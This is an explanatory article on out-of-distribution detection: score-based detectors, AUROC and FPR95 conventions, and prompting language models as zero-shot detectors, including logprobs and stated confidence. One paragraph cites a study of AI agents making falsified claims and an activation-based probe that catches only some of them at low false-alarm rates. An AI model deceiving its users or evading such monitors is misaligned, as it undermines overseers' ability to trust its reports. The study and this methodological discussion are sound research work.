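# Large language models as zero-shot out-of-distribution detectors, and how to compare them with score-based detectors

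## Out-of-distribution detection, scores and error rates

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input belongs to the classes, or the kind of data, that a machine-learning system is meant to accept. Inputs that belong are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers add a detector because most classifiers cannot decline an input, and a confident label on an OOD input looks the same as one on an ID input. For about a decade, most detectors have worked by giving each input a score and rejecting inputs that score too low. It takes less work to describe the accepted classes to a large language model in a prompt and ask whether an input fits. However, the model usually replies with a verdict and no score, and the standard measures of a detector all require a score.

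Suppose a library uses a classifier to sort computer-science papers into seven topics, and somebody uploads a paper on the history of the string quartet. None of the seven labels fits, but the classifier still assigns one, such as neural networks, because it can only choose among the seven. Papers on the seven topics are ID, the string-quartet paper is OOD, and a working detector would stop it before it was filed.

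That paper is OOD relative to the list of topics. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD relative to the classes of the task at hand, regardless of the data used in pre-training (the general training that comes before any particular task). The paper is therefore OOD even though a large language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about string quartets. For systems that have no list of classes, researchers use a statistical definition. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as OOD when its probability under the distribution of the training data falls below a cutoff. Its example is a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe.

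To test a detector, researchers need inputs that they already know are in or out of distribution. They usually withhold some classes of a labelled dataset from training and use members of those classes as the OOD inputs at test time. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting label shift and withholds roughly 10% to 40% of the classes, sometimes at random and sometimes by theme. The theme should matter a good deal. Papers on machine learning and papers on theory share terms and cite each other, so a detector that must accept one topic and reject the other has a harder task than one that only has to reject inputs about music.

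The term "label shift" can mislead because its meaning varies between authors. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) reserve it for changes such as reweighted classes and mislabelled data, and call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Even two studies that both report label shift on the same dataset can describe tasks of quite different difficulty. Cora, a widely used collection, holds 2,708 papers in seven topics, according to *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* (2025) follows a common split that keeps three topics as ID and treats the other four as OOD, well beyond the 40% at which Wang and colleagues stop.

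### From a score to a verdict

A score-based detector computes a number S(x) for each input x, its soft score, and compares that number with a threshold λ:

$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

The score can come from a classifier's output, from the internal representation of the input, or from a model of the data itself. Jaziri and colleagues observe that most modern detectors take this form whichever source they use. The threshold is usually set using ID data alone. The engineer runs a held-out set of ID examples through the detector and picks the λ that lets 95% of them pass. This is convenient because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. Here, a higher score means "more likely ID". Some detectors, including the one by Wang and colleagues, use the opposite convention,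 and negating the score converts between the two.

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. A classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to one, and the score is the largest share:

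$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{y} \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

This is not the probability that the input is ID. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the largest share averaged 91%. Detection depends only on how the inputs rank, and real digits still scored higher than noise about nine times in ten.

The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It uses the same logits without dividing them into shares:

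$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

They also allow a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.94, and so do logits of 10, 7 and 6, but the energy scores are 4.1 and 10.1. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which an ID image and an OOD image have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

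### Error rates and the ROC curve

Every threshold trades one kind of mistake against another. If it is too high, the detector rejects inputs it should accept; if it is too low, OOD inputs get through. Two rates keep track of this. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts as ID:

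$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{ID inputs accepted}}{\text{all ID inputs}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{OOD inputs accepted}}{\text{all OOD inputs}}$$

The two rates together make up an operating point. Suppose the library tries its detector on ten papers, five on the listed topics and five on other topics. The table ranks these invented papers by score and gives the operating point for a threshold set at each paper's score.

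| Score of the paper | True status | TPR with the threshold here | FPR with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | ID | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | ID | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | OOD | 40% | 20% |
| 0.88 | ID | 60% | 20% |
| 0.74 | ID | 80% | 20% |
| 0.60 | OOD | 80% | 40% |
| 0.52 | ID | 100% | 40% |
| 0.45 | OOD | 100% | 60% |
| 0.30 | OOD | 100% | 80% |
| 0.15 | OOD | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, starting from the corner where the detector accepts nothing. For each row down the table, the curve moves one step up if the paper is ID and one step right if it is OOD. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up to a TPR of 100% before turning right.

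The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input outranks a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half. The ten papers form 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD paper. The OOD paper at 0.90 outranks three ID papers and the OOD paper at 0.60 outranks one, so the ranking is right in 21 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts, used the other five as OOD, and got an AUROC of 0.75 from the maximum softmax probability. With six news topics from the Reuters collection as ID and two as OOD, they got 0.92.

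FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID papers, the TPR moves in jumps of 20 points, so it first reaches 95% at a threshold of 0.52, where the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 40%. In test sets with thousands of inputs, the jumps are too small to matter.

AUROC and FPR95 can lead to rather different judgements of the same detector. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Liu and colleagues replaced the maximum softmax probability with the energy score and cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so a large improvement in one part of the curve may barely change the total. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) make the same point more generally in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. They note that two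 classifiers can have equal areas while one is clearly better at the threshold that matters, and that the area doesn't help in choosing that threshold.

### Which class counts as positive

The word "positive" in these rates is a convention, and the literature has not settled on one. ID is the positive class in what follows, as it is for Ming and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made OOD the positive class. Their TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and their FPR is the share of ID inputs that set off a false alarm. Converting is simple:

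$$\text{TPR}_{\text{OOD positive}} = 1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{ID positive}}, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{OOD positive}} = 1 - \text{TPR}_{\text{ID positive}}$$

Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, every pairwise comparison stays the same. It does change FPR95. To catch at least 95% of the OOD papers in the table, the library has to reject every paper scoring 0.90 or below, including three of its five ID papers. FPR95 is then 60%, up from 40% for the same detector and the same ten papers. So the average FPR95 of 34.9% that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report for the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with the 51.04% that Liu and colleagues report, because the two figures count different kinds of error and come from different OOD test sets.

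A paper may also state one convention and use another. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, declares OOD the positive class but measures FPR at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which is the ID-positive definition. The safest course is to check which inputs the 95% refers to.

Safety research tends to treat the harmful case as the positive class, as a medical test does with a disease. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.6% on harmless conversations that resemble scams, meaning that the system flagged 5 of 76. If harmless conversations are instead the positive (ID) class, the same result is a TPR of 93.4%, and a false positive is a missed scam.

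*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, follows the same practice, and its results also show that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most positives when the false-alarm rate is kept low. Its detector for falsified claims, a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If neutral behaviour is treated as ID and ID is the positive class, the stricter setting has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 81.1%, which most people would consider poor.

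### Zero-shot detection with a score

The detectors so far rely on a classifier trained on examples of the ID classes. A zero-shot detector skips that training and uses a general pre-trained model, together with the names or a description of the classes. Maximum concept matching, the method of Ming and colleagues, is zero-shot and still produces a score. So although prompted language models are usually zero-shot too, that is not why they lack a score.

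It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to turn both into vectors, so that an image lands close to text that describes it. For each class name the detector writes a short sentence on the pattern "this is a photo of a dog" and computes its vector. It then computes the vector of the incoming image and takes the cosine similarity sᵢ(x) between the image and each of the K sentences. A softmax over the similarities gives the score:

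$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the similarities, and Ming and colleagues mostly leave it at 1. An image of a dog should match one sentence distinctly better than the others, whereas an image of something off the list tends to match all of them about equally, which lowers the largest share. The softmax helps when the list of classes is long. With the thousand classes of the ImageNet-1k image collection as ID, the average FPR95 was 42.74% with the softmax and 69.08% when the score was the largest similarity.

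The method's performance depends heavily on the task. With car models as the ID classes and photographs of nature, scenes and textures as OOD, the average FPR95 was 0.08%, but this is among the easiest OOD detection tasks because cars look so different from the OOD images. On ImageNet-1k, the average was 38.17% with a larger CLIP model. Ming and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of that model using ImageNet's labelled examples. The trained classifier's maximum softmax probability did worse than the zero-shot method, at 53.71%, while its energy score did better, at 29.42%.

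All of these are FPR95 figures, which Ming and colleagues could compute because they could rank the similarities and adjust the threshold. A language model that receives the same class names in a prompt and replies with one word provides no scores to rank, so FPR95 cannot be computed from its replies.

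## How a language model is asked, and why only a verdict comes back

Wang and colleagues gave this task to two hosted language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Neither model had been trained on the task. Each request contained a list of categories, one text and a few instructions, and the model had to answer with a single whole number.

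### From the prompt to an operating point

The prompt lists K known categories, numbered 0 to K−1, and identifies them as the ID classes. The model should output a category's number if the text "clearly belongs" to it, and K if the text belongs to none of them. The prompt rules out any explanation or extra text and ends with an example of the correct format, the number 3.

Wang and colleagues keep four of Cora's seven topics as ID and withhold the other three, so K is 4. The numbers 0 to 3 stand for the ID topics, and 4 stands for OOD. Suppose the listed topics are neural networks (0), genetic algorithms (1), reinforcement learning (2) and theory (3), and the model is given the title and abstract of an invented paper on Bayesian methods for training neural networks. The paper's Cora label is probabilistic methods, one of the withheld topics, so the correct answer is 4, but the model writes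 0.

A short program then turns the answer a(x) into a verdict:

$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } a(x) \in \{0, 1, \dots, K-1\} \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } a(x) = K \end{cases}$$

Here the verdict is ID, and the paper counts as a false positive. The number in the answer identifies a category and isn't a score, so a paper with the answer 3 is no more likely to be OOD than one with the answer 0. For detection, it doesn't matter which of the listed topics the model picks. If it labels a theory paper as neural networks, that is still a true positive, because theory is also on the list. The numbering can cause errors, though, because a model that counted the topics from 1 would write 4 for a theory paper, and the program would treat that as OOD.

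One of the three Cora splits has 1,412 papers on the listed topics and 1,296 on the withheld ones. Suppose somebody sends all of them to a model, and it answers with a number from 0 to 3 for 1,200 of the ID papers and 400 of the OOD papers. Then

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{1200}{1412} \approx 85.0\%, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{400}{1296} \approx 30.9\%$$

These 2,708 requests produce one operating point, whereas a score-based detector would produce a curve. They can't give an FPR95, because reaching a TPR of 95% would require accepting some of the 212 ID papers the model rejected, and the answers don't show which of those it came closest to accepting.

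### What out-of-distribution means for a pre-trained model

The Bayesian paper is OOD only because its topic is missing from the list. Ming and colleagues defined OOD this way for CLIP, and *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) extends the definition to models that take images and text and reply in words. Kim and colleagues do this because they consider "outside the training distribution" hard to apply to a model trained on so much data from so many domains.

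Outsiders mostly don't know what a commercial model's training data contains, so they can't check whether an input lies outside it. A model trained on a large share of the public internet has probably seen many of Cora's papers, or at least a lot of similar text, on the withheld topics as much as on the listed ones. By the conventional definition, nearly every paper in the test might therefore be ID, leaving almost nothing to detect.

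Because the list in the prompt defines what counts as OOD, the same paper can be ID under one list and OOD under another. Wang and colleagues withhold three of Cora's seven topics in each of three splits: topics 0, 1 and 2 in one, 1, 3 and 4 in another, and 2, 5 and 6 in the last (using Cora's own numbering). A paper on topic 1 is therefore OOD in two of the splits and ID in the other. A trained classifier has to learn each split from examples, but the language model only needs a different prompt.

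Under this definition, the verdict is weak evidence of whether an input resembles the model's training data. A neural-networks paper in a language that was rare in that data is ID, even though the model may well misinterpret it. A list of classes also can't express some kinds of shift. Wang and colleagues test other detectors on papers from later years than the ID papers, and on papers in which they have replaced words and added typing errors. The topics stay the same in both cases, so a prompt containing only topic names provides no basis for rejecting these papers. This is presumably why they test language models only on label shift.

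The definition also depends on how well the class names separate the classes. Cora assigns each paper one topic, but a paper on Bayesian neural networks fits both "neural networks" and "probabilistic methods". If the paper is labeled "probabilistic methods" and that class is removed from the list, "neural networks" is a defensible answer but still counts as an error.

### How the wording sets the operating point

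The prompt has no threshold λ to adjust. The closest equivalent is the word "clearly", which sets a stricter standard than "belongs" alone. If the prompt asked whether the text could plausibly belong to a listed category, the model would presumably accept more in-distribution and out-of-distribution papers, raising both the TPR and the FPR. Whoever writes the prompt therefore sets the operating point, probably without meaning to, and learns where it is only from the results.

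The instructions also leave out texts that belong to a listed class, but not clearly. They cover only texts that clearly belong to one and texts that belong to none. These borderline cases are the ones a threshold is supposed to settle, but the model has to choose a side without guidance from the prompt.

Other parts of the prompt also affect the operating point, including the option to answer K. When Kim and colleagues gave their models only the class names, the answers for OOD images often matched none of them, because a model could name what was in the picture or decline to classify it. They therefore added a class called "none of these classes" and explained its purpose in the prompt. Even so, they conclude that these models tend to avoid answers outside the categories in the prompt. They suggest this may be because the models trained on images paired with matching text and so tend to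 look for a match, or because later training to suit human preferences made them less willing to look beyond what a prompt offers. Either tendency would raise both the TPR and the FPR.

The example answer may have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found that a model given a single example tended to copy it, whether the image was ID or OOD, so they provided one example of each kind. Wang and colleagues' prompt has only one example, and on Cora its answer, 3, is a listed category. Kim and colleagues worked with images and asked for much longer answers, so the effect may not carry over to a one-digit reply about a text. Changing the example to K would be an easy test.

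Rewording the prompt and rerunning the test is a poor substitute for adjusting a threshold to get a different operating point. Lowering the threshold λ can only add inputs to the set the detector accepts. A new wording, however, may lead the model to accept some papers it used to reject and reject some it used to accept, so the points from several prompts need not lie on a single curve.

### Where the graded information disappears

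The model does compute graded scores before it answers. It produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a numeral. To choose the next token, it computes a logit for every token v in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities p(v), as in a classifier. With four listed topics, every valid answer is a single digit and normally a single token, so the probabilities of the tokens 0 to 4 at the answer's position show how close the choice was. The table gives invented probabilities for four papers, with the same list of topics as before.

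| Paper and its true status | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training of neural networks (ID) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | ID |
| Learning theory for neural networks (ID) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 4 | OOD |
| Bayesian training of neural networks (OOD) | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0 | ID |
| Reasoning from past legal cases (OOD) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 4 | OOD |

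Decoding turns the probabilities into text. The simplest method, which the table uses, takes the most probable token. The verdicts are then right for two papers out of four, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 50%, which is no better than chance. But the probabilities separate the papers perfectly if 1 − p(4) is used as a soft score, since the ID papers get 0.99 and 0.60 and the OOD papers get 0.58 and 0.12. Real probabilities won't usually separate papers this cleanly, but the example shows that a verdict can lose information that distinguishes ID from OOD papers.

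The learning-theory paper is rejected even though its listed topics have a combined probability of 0.60, which favours ID. Decoding compares single tokens, and the 0.60 is split almost evenly between neural networks and theory, so the token 4 wins with 0.40. A paper that fits two listed topics can therefore be harder to accept than a paper that fits one.

Many services instead sample the token at random according to the model's probabilities. The Bayesian paper would then be labeled ID in about 58% of requests and OOD in the other 42%, so the verdict from a single request depends partly on chance. Setting the softmax temperature close to 0 concentrates the probability on the top token, so sampling almost always picks it, as the simplest method does.

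The decoded text doesn't include the model's probabilities, but the provider's software still has them and could return them with the answer. If it doesn't, graded information can only come from the text, and here the prompt tells the model to output only the number. Without that rule, the model could have added that the paper has a strong probabilistic side, or stated a confidence.

### Which hosted models return token probabilities

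Providers that return token probabilities send them as logarithms, called logprobs, so a probability of 0.52 arrives as −0.65. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for services that host models, includes a setting for how many of the most likely tokens to return at each position. Five would be enough for the Cora prompt if they were the digits 0 to 4. Whether such a request works depends on the provider and the model.

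Developers have obtained logprobs from both models that Wang and colleagues used. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using logprobs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and having to drop them after moving to GPT-5 mini. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they work perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 nano, another older OpenAI model, also provides them, and *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* contains a working request for its 20 most likely tokens.

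Newer models offer less access to logprobs. J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, and the reply was that this is intended and applies to all the 3.X models.

At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on reasoning, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the logprob settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they don't return token probabilities, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra. The same rule covers the temperature setting, so developers can't use it to make Astra's verdicts more repeatable.

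GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept "none", so according to the guide they may return logprobs. This is worth testing before building a detector on it, because the GPT-5 models behaved erratically even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when more than one was requested. Another user then got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

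In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels. The logprobs arrived normally until the developer turned on Structured Outputs, a feature that restricts the answer to a fixed format. After that, the list of logprobs came back empty. This is inconvenient for OOD detection, where a fixed format helps ensure that every answer is a valid category number.

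Even if a provider returned logprobs with reasoning on, the ones for the final digit would probably be less useful, because the model has already written out its reasoning by then. If that reasoning concludes that the paper is about neural networks, the digit 0 follows with a probability near 1, however close the decision was. These restrictions on access apply only to hosted models. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computers can read the logits directly.

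### Whether language models can produce a soft score

Wang and colleagues compare their detector with language models by error rates alone because, they write, language models "cannot produce soft OOD scores". This is wrong about the models themselves. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash compute a probability for every possible answer, and developers have retrieved those probabilities from both. Kim and colleagues had already used a different method in 2024. They asked GPT-4o and several other models to state a confidence for each class, then calculated AUROC and FPR95 from the replies.

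Under this protocol, the model returns a verdict without a score because the prompt allows only one category number and the request doesn't include logprobs. A score is also harder to get from a hosted reasoning model in late 2026 than it was from the two models that Wang and colleagues tested, because token probabilities are often unavailable.

OpenAI now sells graded answers through a separate service, the Decisions API. According to OpenAI, the API runs on GPT-6 Luna, entered beta on October 6, 2026, and became generally available on October 22. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three types of answer. A "choice" is one of the developer's options, a "score" is a rating of the input against the levels of a rubric, and a "predicate" is an estimate of the probability that a condition is true.

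Wang and colleagues' prompt would translate most naturally into a choice among five options, which again gives only a verdict. A developer could instead use a predicate to ask whether the text belongs to any of the four listed topics, and would then get a probability that can be used to rank papers and set a threshold. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. If many inputs score exactly 0.0, no threshold can separate them. The score would then be coarse, though any score with more than two values allows a choice of operating points. Box, which uses the service to classify and route business documents, already sends its lower-confidence cases to human reviewers.

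## Asking the model to state its confidence as a number

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt. The Cora prompt could ask how likely the text is to belong to one of the four listed topics, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reply would serve as a soft score. This works with any model that follows instructions, including the hosted reasoning models that return no token probabilities, and it adds only a few tokens to the answer. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the reply, and the number may not vary much from one input to the next.

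What the number means depends on the wording. Suppose the prompt asks for a verdict and a confidence c in that verdict, between 0 and 1. A paper rejected with a confidence of 0.95 should rank below a paper accepted with a confidence of 0.55, but the raw numbers put it above. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, convert the number first. They work on yes-or-no classification, and for OOD detection their conversion becomes

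$$S(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the verdict is ID} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the verdict is OOD} \end{cases}$$

The two papers then score 0.05 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence has a bad reputation partly because of studies that skip this step. Another solution is to ask the model for a separate confidence in each class.

### A confidence for every class

Kim and colleagues took this second route in their tests on images. Their prompt lists the ID classes and the option "none of these classes", and gives three reasons for choosing it: the model cannot place the image in a listed class, is not sure that the image belongs to one, or judges that the image needs a different class. The second reason probably affects the operating point, because it tells the model to reject an image when in doubt. The prompt then asks for a confidence between 0.00 and 100.00 for every class,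 with the highest number going to the predicted class. Kim and colleagues did not require the numbers to add up to 100, because they got better answers without that rule, particularly for OOD images.

A softmax then turns the numbers into shares. If c₁, …, c_K are the confidences for the ID classes and c₀ is the confidence for "none of these classes", the score is the largest share that goes to an ID class:

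$$S(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le K} \frac{e^{c_i}}{e^{c_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{c_j}}$$

This formula exaggerates every gap between confidences on a scale from 0 to 100. Without rescaling, a lead of 5 points over a single rival already gives a score of 0.993. In one example, GPT-4o gave an ID photograph of a centipede confidences of 45 for "snail", 40 for "centipede" and 80 for "none of these classes". The highest ID confidence is 45, but the score is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Such small scores can still rank images if the software keeps enough digits. High scores may become tied, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1 for any lead of more than about 37 points.

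### Results on ImageNet200

The main test used the ImageNet200 benchmark, which has 200 classes of objects and animals as ID and five other image collections as OOD. Two of these, NINCO and SSB-Hard, are "near-OOD", meaning that their images resemble the ID classes. The other three, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, are "far-OOD". To save time and money, Kim and colleagues ran 25% of the benchmark, which came to 23,031 single-image queries, 2,200 of them ID and 20,831 OOD. SSB-Hard, the hardest collection, supplied 11,770 of the OOD images, so it accounts for more than half the weight in the overall figures.

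| Model | AUROC, all OOD | FPR95, all OOD | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.50% | 23.50% | 2.06% | 38.95% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 85.74% | 32.97% | 1.53% | 55.24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.69% | 49.01% | 9.23% | 78.41% |
| OpenCLIP | 83.54% | 61.42% | 42.76% | 71.48% |
| InternVL2-26B | 61.63% | 75.95% | 36.69% | 94.21% |
| InternVL2-76B | 74.14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
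| GLM-4v | 77.86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP and does not generate text. The other models output their confidence in words and digits, and their results exclude unusable answers.

GPT-4o did best overall, and stated confidence was good enough to compete with conventional scores. GPT-4o had a lower FPR95 on all five OOD collections than AugMix+ASH, a detector built on an ordinary image classifier, although the AugMix+ASH figures come from the whole benchmark. AugMix+ASH reached 19.14% on iNaturalist and 71.22% on SSB-Hard. These language models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest, but the way their scores behave is still relevant.

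The two InternVL2 models, which have downloadable weights, show the problem. The larger one has a much better AUROC than the smaller one but a worse FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible result. The contrast is sharper with the CIFAR-10 classes as ID, where InternVL2-76B had an AUROC of 94.29%, which most people would call good, but still had an FPR95 of 100%.

### Why FPR95 can reach 100%

An FPR95 of 100% means the detector could not accept 95% of the ID images without also accepting every OOD image. Kim and colleagues trace this to extreme scores. The models typically gave 100 to one class and 0 to all the others, so most scores were 0% or 100%. GPT-4o produced some intermediate scores, but InternVL2-76B produced almost none.

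A threshold accepts either all the images that share a score or none of them. If more than 5% of the ID images have the lowest score, the detector can reach a TPR of 95% only with the threshold at that score, where it accepts every image.

The change is very abrupt. Suppose a detector gives only two scores, and that 951 of 1,000 ID images and 20 of 1,000 OOD images get the higher one. A threshold at the higher score gives a TPR of 95.1%, so the FPR95 is 2%. If the detector now gives the lower score to two more ID images, the TPR falls to 94.9%, and the FPR95 jumps to 100%. AUROC barely notices. For a score with two values, counting ties as half gives

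$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

where both rates are those at the higher score. The AUROC is 0.9655 before the change and 0.9645 after it.

Another convention would give a much lower FPR95. In the second case, the detector could accept each lower-scoring image with probability 1/51. On average, this would add one ID image and about 19 OOD images, giving a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 3.9%. Linear interpolation between the two neighbouring points on the ROC curve gives the same FPR, but no fixed threshold achieves it.

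*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows that the ranking of confidence methods can depend on how the evaluation curve is drawn between thresholds. The paper compares five ways of getting a confidence from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and measures how accuracy rises as the system declines more of the uncertain cases. Repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed ranked first with straight lines between the available thresholds, but last with steps. The paper recommends steps, which reflect only the thresholds that exist. AUROC with ties counted as half corresponds to straight lines, so it credits a coarse score with operating points that a fixed threshold cannot reach.

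### One model with three very different FPR95s

Kim and colleagues also ran InternVL2-76B on a 5% sample of the benchmark, with 4,170 images. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 2.20% on that sample and 100% on the 25% sample, while its AUROC was 96.43% and 95.57%, respectively. Tied confidence scores probably explain the jump in FPR95, and the model seems to have been close to the point where ties change that metric sharply. This is an inference from the published figures, but the arithmetic supports it quite strongly.

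If the score has only two values, the formula for AUROC can be turned round to find the TPR at the higher score:

$$\text{TPR} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 + \text{FPR}$$

For iNaturalist in the 5% sample, this gives a TPR of 2 × 0.9643 − 1 + 0.0220 = 0.9506, or 95.1%. The ID images are the same for every OOD collection, so the TPR should be the same too, and each of the other four collections also gives 95.1%. This agreement would be unlikely unless the scores were almost entirely two-valued.

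The 5% sample contained 385 ID images with usable answers. A TPR of 95.06% means the model accepted 366 of these and rejected 19. If it had rejected one more, the TPR would have been 94.8% and the FPR95 would have risen to about 100%.

On the 25% sample, the TPR at the higher score must have been below 95%. The exact value is unknown, but it was about 93.3% if the model again accepted about 2.2% of the iNaturalist images. Kim and colleagues also report results for the 5,707 images in the 25% sample that all the compared models answered usably. The table shows the results for all three sets.

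| Images used | AUROC, all OOD | FPR95, all OOD | FPR95, iNaturalist | Inferred TPR at the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% sample | 74.14% | 100% | 100% | About 93% |
| Images all models could answer | 73.00% | 50.44% | 2.20% | 96.4% |
| 5% sample | 75.30% | 44.46% | 2.20% | 95.1% |

The FPR95 of 100% therefore gives a poor idea of how InternVL2-76B would perform. By the same arithmetic, a user who followed its verdicts on the 25% sample would have accepted about 93% of the ID images and about 45% of the OOD images, which is bad but far from useless.

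InternVL2-26B's "FPR95" of 75.95% is its FPR at a TPR of about 99.2%. Its scores were also almost two-valued, and about 99.2% of the ID images received the higher value, so no threshold gave a TPR close to 95%. An FPR95 computed from such coarse scores is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the TPR at the threshold used.

### Letting the model suggest other classes

Kim and colleagues also developed a two-stage method called Reflexive Guidance, or ReGuide, which uses the model's ability to recognise images to find alternatives to the ID classes. In the first stage, the model generates 40 class names from the image, 20 that should be visually similar to it and 20 that should be dissimilar. A program removes any suggestion identical to the name of an ID class. In the second stage, the model answers the original prompt with the remaining suggestions added to the list as OOD classes,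 and "none of these classes" stays on the list as a fallback. The score is still the largest share given to an ID class, but the model now divides the shares among the suggested classes as well.

For example, a model had classified an OOD picture of a doughnut as a bagel, an ID class. With ReGuide, it could choose "chocolate dipped donut", one of its own suggestions. The first stage is short, and Kim and colleagues estimate that with the InternVL2 models, the whole procedure takes 1.14 times as much computation as the original prompt. They tested ReGuide on the 5% sample.

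| Model | AUROC, before and after | FPR at 95% TPR, before and after | FPR at 90% TPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.11% → 93.19% | 73.12% → 10.27% | 73.12% → 10.24% |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.30% → 90.60% | 44.46% → 64.36% | 44.46% → 8.92% |
| GPT-4o | 89.85% → 94.61% | 19.34% → 25.66% | 15.62% → 4.02% |

AUROC rose for all three models, and most for the weakest. This works well only when the suggestions come from the image. When GPT-4o instead suggested one fixed set of extra classes from the ID class names alone, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose to only 65.88%.

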